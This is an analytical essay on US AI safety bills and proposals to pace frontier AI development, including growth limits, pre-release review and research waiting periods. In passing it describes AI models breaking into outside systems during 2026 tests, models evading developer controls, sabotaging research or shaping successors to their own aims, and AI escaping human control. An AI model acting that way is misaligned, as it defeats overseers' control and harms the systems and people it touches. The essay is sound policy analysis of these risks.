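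A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem by measuring results. It could use METR's time horizon. GPT-5 could handle three-hour tasks in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks six months later. If a single company had built both, a rule that let the time horizon double every four months would have permitted about 8.5 hours by then, and the company would have had to hold the second model back for another two months.

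A model can't be scored until it exists, so a limit on capabilities can delay a model's use more easily than its training. The measurements are also rough. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company accused of breaking a limit of 1.5 could cite a credible estimate below it. Companies would also have a reason to test their models badly, because a low score this year would leave more room for growth.

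Even an imperfect limit would give inspectors more time. Take the ability described earlier, whose success rate rises from 5% to 95% as effective compute triples, and assume a company improves its models in many small steps.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time for the ability to emerge | Checks during that time, if officials test every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 225-fold | 2.4 months | None or one |
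| 12-fold | 5.3 months | One or two |
| 4-fold | 9.5 months | Three or four |

In the first row, quarterly checks would miss the whole rise about a fifth of the time. In the last row, officials would have at least three chances to see the ability while it was still developing.

This assumes that models grow in small steps, but a company could obey a fourfold annual limit by training nothing for a year and then building a model four times as large. The ability could then appear all at once. CAISI would need to limit the size of each step as well as the annual rate, perhaps by requiring a test at every doubling.

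### The 18-month delay

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, companies would not have to meet its main requirements until January 2029. If time horizons kept doubling every three months, models would by then be handling tasks 64 times as long as when the bill was signed.

Some delay is hard to avoid because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards. FRONTIER's July version gave its office 180 days for each of three sets of rules, but American agencies often need longer to finish one.

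SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model. Rep. Jacobs's office describes these in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". But the evaluators who would find such a danger would start work a year and a half later. Until then, the Secretary would depend on companies, employees, state authorities and findings from the voluntary audits. Congress could close much of this gap without waiting for finished safety standards by requiring companies, from the first day, to send CAISI their existing test results and notify it before they use a new model internally.

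The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bipartisan bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would also help in an emergency. Developers would have to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to act, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). This is a sensible precaution against abilities that nobody predicted. However, an order could not stop copies of a model that other people have already downloaded, and officials would still have to learn that something is wrong before issuing one.

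### Can danger from an unseen ability be "imminent"?

In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An ability to help make chemical weapons would not qualify.

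The Food and Drug Administration's regulations let officials find an "imminent hazard" at any point in the chain of events that may lead to harm, even before anyone is injured. If a court read "imminent" in Anthropic's draft the same way, it might accept as sufficient evidence a test in which a model guided novices through most of the work of making a pathogen, even if millions of people were not due to get access for another two weeks. The ability could be entirely new, as long as somebody had measured it.

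Without such a measurement, the government would have very little to bring to court. Suppose evaluators give a model 300 attempts at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, this shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1%, because

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would still succeed about 50 times in 10,000 attempts by malicious users. But no judge would call 300 failures in a row proof of imminent danger, so the release would go ahead under Anthropic's draft. If the burden of proof were instead on the developer to show that the success rate was below one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 failures in a row, and the same 300 would lead to more testing.

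The draft would also make it hard to act on a small chance of an enormous loss. If experts thought a new class of model had a 2% chance of enabling an attack that killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 200 deaths, four times the draft's figure. A 2% chance may be unacceptable, but it is hard to call imminent. SAFE's emergency power has a similar weakness, since "immediate" is no easier to prove. But SAFE would eventually add ordinary safety standards that a model must meet whether or not anyone has found a danger.

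Anthropic's draft would also let evaluators delay reporting a danger. They would examine companies periodically and tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. If they discovered a dangerous ability on the third day of a 30-day assessment, they could wait until day 33 to report it. Starting the 72 hours at the discovery would add almost no burden, and the report would be due by day 6.

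Many safety advocates objected to the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the bill followed proposals the company had been promoting since June, and called them "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company conceded that the wording of the part that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The promised rewrite does not cover the imminence test.

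### Access before release, and who has to sue

In September, opponents had already blocked a simpler Senate bill that would have given the government access to advanced models 45 days before release. That is enough time for a serious examination, and officials would not have needed any suspicion to begin one. This makes the bill better suited to abrupt capabilities than a rule that requires evidence of imminent harm before officials can act. But access only gives officials information, and to prevent a release they also need the power to object. Access 45 days before release may also come after the company has been using the model itself for months.

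The workload would be manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If each released a new model every two months, officials would receive 30 models a year. If each review took 45 days, they would be examining three or four models at a time. The institute suggests that at this scale government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, which supports SAFE's approach. It also warns that a pre-release testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to test allows.

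That warning applies most strongly to MONITOR. If the government received 30 applications a year and could finish 20, then after two years 20 models would be waiting, a full year's work. Under FRONTIER, an overworked office would instead let models through. A fixed deadline for licensing decisions would reduce the risk of a backlog, but only if Congress also paid for enough staff to meet it.

The bill text that Sen. Warner's office (2026) published in July covers any model that shows, "or could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This definition avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold and accounts for abilities that appear only after fine-tuning. But like any trigger based on capability, it misses abilities that nobody has tested for, so the bill would also need a compute threshold for the largest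 models.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. By mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still arguing about who would test the models.

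Under their plan, a company could challenge a refusal in federal court. Under Anthropic's draft, Stanciuc reports, the government would have to convince a court before it could block anything. This difference largely determines whether the model can be released during the court case. If the company has to sue, the model normally stays off the market until a judge intervenes, but if the government has to sue, the company can release the model unless officials first obtain an emergency order. If the company publishes the weights before the government wins its case, the ruling would come too late to have any effect.

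### Objections to blocking powers

The White House's most common objection concerns China. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September Trump described calls for regulation as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, had already responded to this objection in July, saying in a release from Rep. Trahan's office that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites" and that the country needed both to stay ahead of its adversaries.

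How much a rule would help China depends on what it delays. A company that waits 45 days to release one model can keep training the next, so it loses some revenue but little of its technical lead. SAFE's limits on growth would slow the research itself, so the objection that they would help China is much stronger. If CAISI set a strict limit and Chinese companies faced none, the American lead would shrink. CAISI could loosen the limits when foreign rivals were close behind, but that is when competition would be pushing companies to take the greatest risks.

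Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules or the regulator to suit themselves. Anthropic's draft is open to this charge because it would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hopes for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. In response, FRONTIER's July version included rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure. SAFE would use government staff, whom the companies would not pay, but staff who work inside a company every day may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there.

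Capture can also come from rules so expensive that only the largest companies can follow them. FRONTIER's assessments were aimed at very large developers, which would spare most start-ups. Jacobs answers that companies now write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems, so a lack of regulation also favours the largest developers. Schiff makes a related argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), citing social media, which Congress left to regulate itself. He wants independent monitors inside every AI company, including those that would not accept them voluntarily.

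Officials could abuse the power to block a model by refusing a company that had offended the president or approving one that had pleased him, and a standard such as "unacceptably dangerous" leaves room for both. Decisions can also vary widely without bad faith, as EPA's decisions on new chemicals did under a single statute. SAFE's sponsors promise "due process", and the Senate negotiators would allow appeals to a federal court. Written reasons and a short deadline for each decision would also help. None of these safeguards requires the government to prove imminent harm, because a court can check whether officials applied a published standard honestly even when the developer bears the burden of proof.

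Delaying models, like delaying drugs, withholds their benefits from the public. If the government reviewed 30 models a year and took 45 days for each, the public would lose almost four model-years of access annually. The harm would be smaller if the government ran its tests alongside the company's own, and greater if a delayed model was good at repairing software flaws that attackers were exploiting. Early access for hospitals and software maintainers could reduce that harm. Maloy defends SAFE by saying that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use, which is a fair demand if the government reviews their evidence promptly.

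All these bills have limited power over open-weight models. An American rule can stop a domestic company from publishing weights, but not a foreign developer from publishing a comparable model a few months later. The government would have to act before publication, because published weights cannot be recalled. The rule could still help, since a few months is long enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws that a new model can find, provided the government uses what it learned from testing to warn them. Some supporters of open models would disagree and conclude that the rule burdens American researchers for nothing.

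## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

Many of the rules described so far follow fixed timetables. California expects a summary every three months, the FDA has 30 days to object to a trial, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. These timetables suit an industry with a steady pace, but AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. METR's evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that the pace can change a lot within a year.

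Suppose a company needs six months to build a successor to its current model, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The gaps between models are then 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 and 1.9 months, and so on. An inspector would see two new models in the first year and six more in the following ten months. If this pattern continued, the gaps would never add up to more than 24 months, however many models the company built, because 6 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 24.

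In practice, something would slow the process down before then. An older talk summary, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, suggests that full automation of AI research might make software progress ten times as fast, but lists possible bottlenecks: good ideas become harder to find, some experiments need a lot of computing power, and companies have to retrain new models from scratch. If training takes one month of a six-month cycle and can't be sped up, and the other five months of work go ten times as fast, the cycle still takes a month and a half. That is four times as fast rather than ten, but an authority that used to have six months to examine each model would have about six weeks.

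### Amodei's proposal

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace of development. The speed limit would be a research waiting period, a set time after training during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones.

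Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine work such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He believes AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and he wants the law to draw a line between these extremes. The law would bar anyone, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

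Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei, quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), argues that even this short delay prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next, and gives researchers more time to study the model first. Anthropic may lengthen the period later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

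Unlike a notify-and-wait rule, a research waiting period runs its full length whatever the tests show, even if no official objects. This makes it useful against capabilities that appear abruptly, because the delay applies even when nobody suspects a danger. It works like the interval between dosing one volunteer and the next that the TGN1412 trial lacked, and it has the same limits.

The wait also ends automatically, like the 60-day wait in the 1938 drug law, so officials who found a dangerous ability on day 70 might have only days to persuade the company to hold back. Amodei's separate proposal would fill this gap by letting the government block internal training and use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

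The wait also doesn't cover everything a dangerous model could do. If a new model could break into corporate networks, Anthropic's pledge would keep it out of capabilities research for two weeks, but staff could still use it for other work. Testers would have to run the model to study it, and the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests. A waiting period therefore also needs secure test environments.

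### Five models, with and without a wait

The length of a waiting period is a poor guide to how much it slows a company down. Suppose a company builds five models in a row, starting on day 0, and each takes 90 days to build. Without a waiting period, the fifth is ready on day 450.

A 75-day wait after each model adds its full length to the schedule if the company depends so heavily on its newest model that work on the next one stops until the wait ends. Four waits separate the five models, so the fifth would then be ready on day 750, ten months later than without the waits.

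A real company would probably carry on with an older model that had completed its wait. If research with the older model goes at a share s of the speed that the newest would allow, then

extra days per model = length of wait × (1 − s).

| Research speed during the wait, compared with using the newest model | Extra days per model | Fifth model ready |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | Day 750 |
| 50% | 37.5 | Day 600 |
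| 80% | 15 | Day 510 |
| 100% | 0 | Day 450 |

The last row also describes a company that would have spent those 75 days waiting for something else, such as the chips for its next training run. With Anthropic's 14 days, the total delay ranges from 56 days if work stops to 11 days if it continues at 80% speed.

These figures assume that the law covers all five models, that the clock starts as soon as training ends, and that the company builds one model at a time. They also assume that building a model always takes 90 days of work at full speed. If models speed up work on their successors, the older model falls further behind during the same 75 days, and s shrinks.

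A simple model captures this effect. Assume that progress is proportional to the ability of the best model the company may use for research. If ability would grow at a rate r without a wait, then with a wait of length W it grows at the rate g that satisfies

g = r × e^(−gW).

A 75-day wait lengthens the time AI ability takes to double from six months to about seven and a half, or from one month to about 2.2. It therefore cuts the slower rate of progress by about a fifth and the faster rate by more than half. This fits Amodei's description of the wait as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

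### How much time would it buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the rule in more detail. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays to two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and the second is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

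| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

So each day of waiting delays the first milestone by roughly one day and the second by roughly two. Several models would probably appear before the first milestone, yet the total delay is only about as long as a single wait, which suggests that the waits overlap a lot. The effect grows later, as in the formula above.

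The estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027, earlier than Congress could realistically pass it, and that it applies to every incremental improvement. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so his version could cause a shorter delay. The figures are also medians from wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

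*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results from a separate run of the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, in which a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. Their agreement with Lifland isn't independent evidence, because both used the same forecasting model. If it overstates how well older AI models can replace the newest one, both sets of estimates are too low.

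### Writing the rule

The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" would need a careful definition. A company could build ten models, each 5% better than the last, and argue that none was a significant advance, although the tenth would be 63% better than the starting point.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law that would compare each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, so small gains would add up until they triggered another wait. To spare harmless models, the law would exempt those below a minimum level of capability. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty.

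Under the same proposal, the waiting period starts when the developer files a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. The developer could not test a weak early version for 60 days and then switch to a stronger one, because any change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents, take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

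During the wait, the company could use the model only for safety testing. This is stricter than Anthropic's pledge, which bars only one purpose. It is also easier to enforce, because an auditor would not have to decide whether an engineer who used the model to repair training software was doing capabilities research. The company could still train the next model in the meantime. annawang argues that blocking this training too would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and would let better methods accumulate for use as soon as the wait ended.

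An overall score can hide a leap in one skill, so even this definition could miss an abrupt capability. The law would then treat the model as a minor update and let the company use it immediately. Requiring a wait for every new version would prevent this but would burden developers that make frequent small repairs. A compromise might be a short wait for every version and a longer one for large advances.

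### Other ways to slow the loop

In August, before Amodei's essay, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described several other ways to slow development. OpenAI proposed another in November. Each depends on a different measurement, and companies could evade each in a different way.

| Rule | What officials must measure | A likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Research waiting period | The date training ended, the gain in capability and the model's uses | Describe capabilities research as some other kind of work |
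| Cap on computing power for AI research | The computing power that research uses | Record research as work for customers |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety work | How the company divides its computing power | Sell capacity to an affiliate that does research |
| Older models only | The age of each model used in research | Train an old model on a new one's answers |
| Blocking on risk assessments | The probability of serious harm | Pick lenient assessors or test weakly |
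| Limits on capability | A score that all companies share | Improve models in ways that do not affect the score |

A temporary pause is the simplest option in the August paper. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The paper treats this as a stopgap until the government can enforce something less drastic.

**Minimum shares.** Next, companies might have to reserve 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. A company that had used half its computing power for capabilities research would then have a tenth as much for it. By Cotra's formula, which weights labour and computing power equally, its progress would slow to about a third of the original rate. If AI later multiplied the company's research labour tenfold, progress would return to the original rate. Lifland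 and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

Auditors might struggle to tell safety work from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to make its models more capable would be giving the results to its rivals. Another weakness of the shares is that a company that doubled its stock of chips would also double the computing power in the 5%. A cap on the total computing power used for research would avoid this, and Lifland prefers such caps to blocking individual models.

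An older-models-only rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is in effect a much longer waiting period. If time horizons double every three months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest model can. A 75-day-old model can handle tasks more than half as long, and a 14-day-old model about 90% as long. Time horizons are not the same as research speed, but the comparison helps explain why a short wait sets a company back so little. The nine-month rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims.

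All these rules aim to limit risk, and a ceiling on risk does so most directly. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require each company to keep its existential risk below, for example, 1% per month. A company that stayed just under that limit would still accumulate a risk of about 11% in a year. Lifland and colleagues think such a system could be the best of all if the government ran it well. For instance, companies would gain by agreeing to use safer algorithms, even if these were ten times less efficient. But the estimates would be subjective, which would make the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Assessors would also have to estimate the probability of abrupt capabilities that no test had found.

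### OpenAI's limits on capability

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. As Reece points out, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it should get.

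A waiting period expires on a set date, whereas a limit on capability would hold until developers had met a safety condition, which is an advantage if safety research goes badly. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay does not specify the first threshold, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

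OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity. The loss OpenAI measured on its own private code fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A shared limit would need loss to be measured on a common set of texts.

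Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes OpenAI's data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, along with figures that show how much progress from reinforcement learning can be missed by measuring loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit based on loss alone would have treated o1, the first reasoning model, as no advance over GPT-4o. Kaplan also warns that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

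OpenAI's plan allows for other measurements alongside perplexity, but it would still need an enforcer. Newton (2026) argues in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that the means to enforce limits on intelligence do not yet exist. Newton believes that no single company or country could impose such limits and that the current US government actively opposes them.

### Is the wait too short?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers Anthropic's two-week wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would be enough for AI to escape human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the escape by 84 days. He compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its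 competitors do.

The gain is 84 days only if nothing useful happens during a wait. If older models kept research going at 80% of full speed, the gain would fall to 17 days, so the 84-day figure is more favorable to Anthropic than it needs to be.

The longer wait also falls short of Amodei's own goal. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining an extra year would require a wait of nearly six months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement.

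Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He also points to the company's decision to postpone its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, to January. In that time it moved more than 100 employees to safety work and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Lifland estimates from his model that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects that this is a slight underestimate.

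A waiting period guarantees people time to study each model before it influences the next, though critics are right that neither wait would delay superintelligence for long. With six weeks between models and no wait, a dangerous tendency in one model could affect its successor before anyone noticed it. The wait must be long enough for a serious examination. Two weeks is probably too short to find problems that emerge only in long tasks, while 60 to 90 days is more plausible.

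### Does it serve Anthropic?

Other critics distrust Anthropic's motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, accepts that his concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside the company would achieve much without legal force, since the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are effective only because the government requires them. Scientific American reported similar doubts about an earlier call by Anthropic for a slowdown, made days after the company confidentially filed to go public.

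The criticism applies well to the 14-day pledge, which Anthropic can drop at any time, as it dropped its promise to pause, but less well to a law. A mandatory research wait would probably hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. Amodei also doesn't want compliance with AI law to protect companies from lawsuits, and would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. Still, the bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws, so lawmakers should judge the company by the bills it supports.

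### Competition with China

A waiting period would slow American research, so the objection about China applies to it as it does to SAFE's growth limits. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China, including controls on chip exports, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

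That effect would make up for only part of the lost ground, since Chinese companies also make their own advances. How much the objection matters therefore depends on the length of the wait. A delay of a few weeks would use up little of the American lead. A nine-month rule could use up far more, and would be much easier to defend if China adopted it too. Lifland thinks the lead is nowhere near long enough for the many years of slowdown he considers necessary, so he puts great weight on an international agreement.
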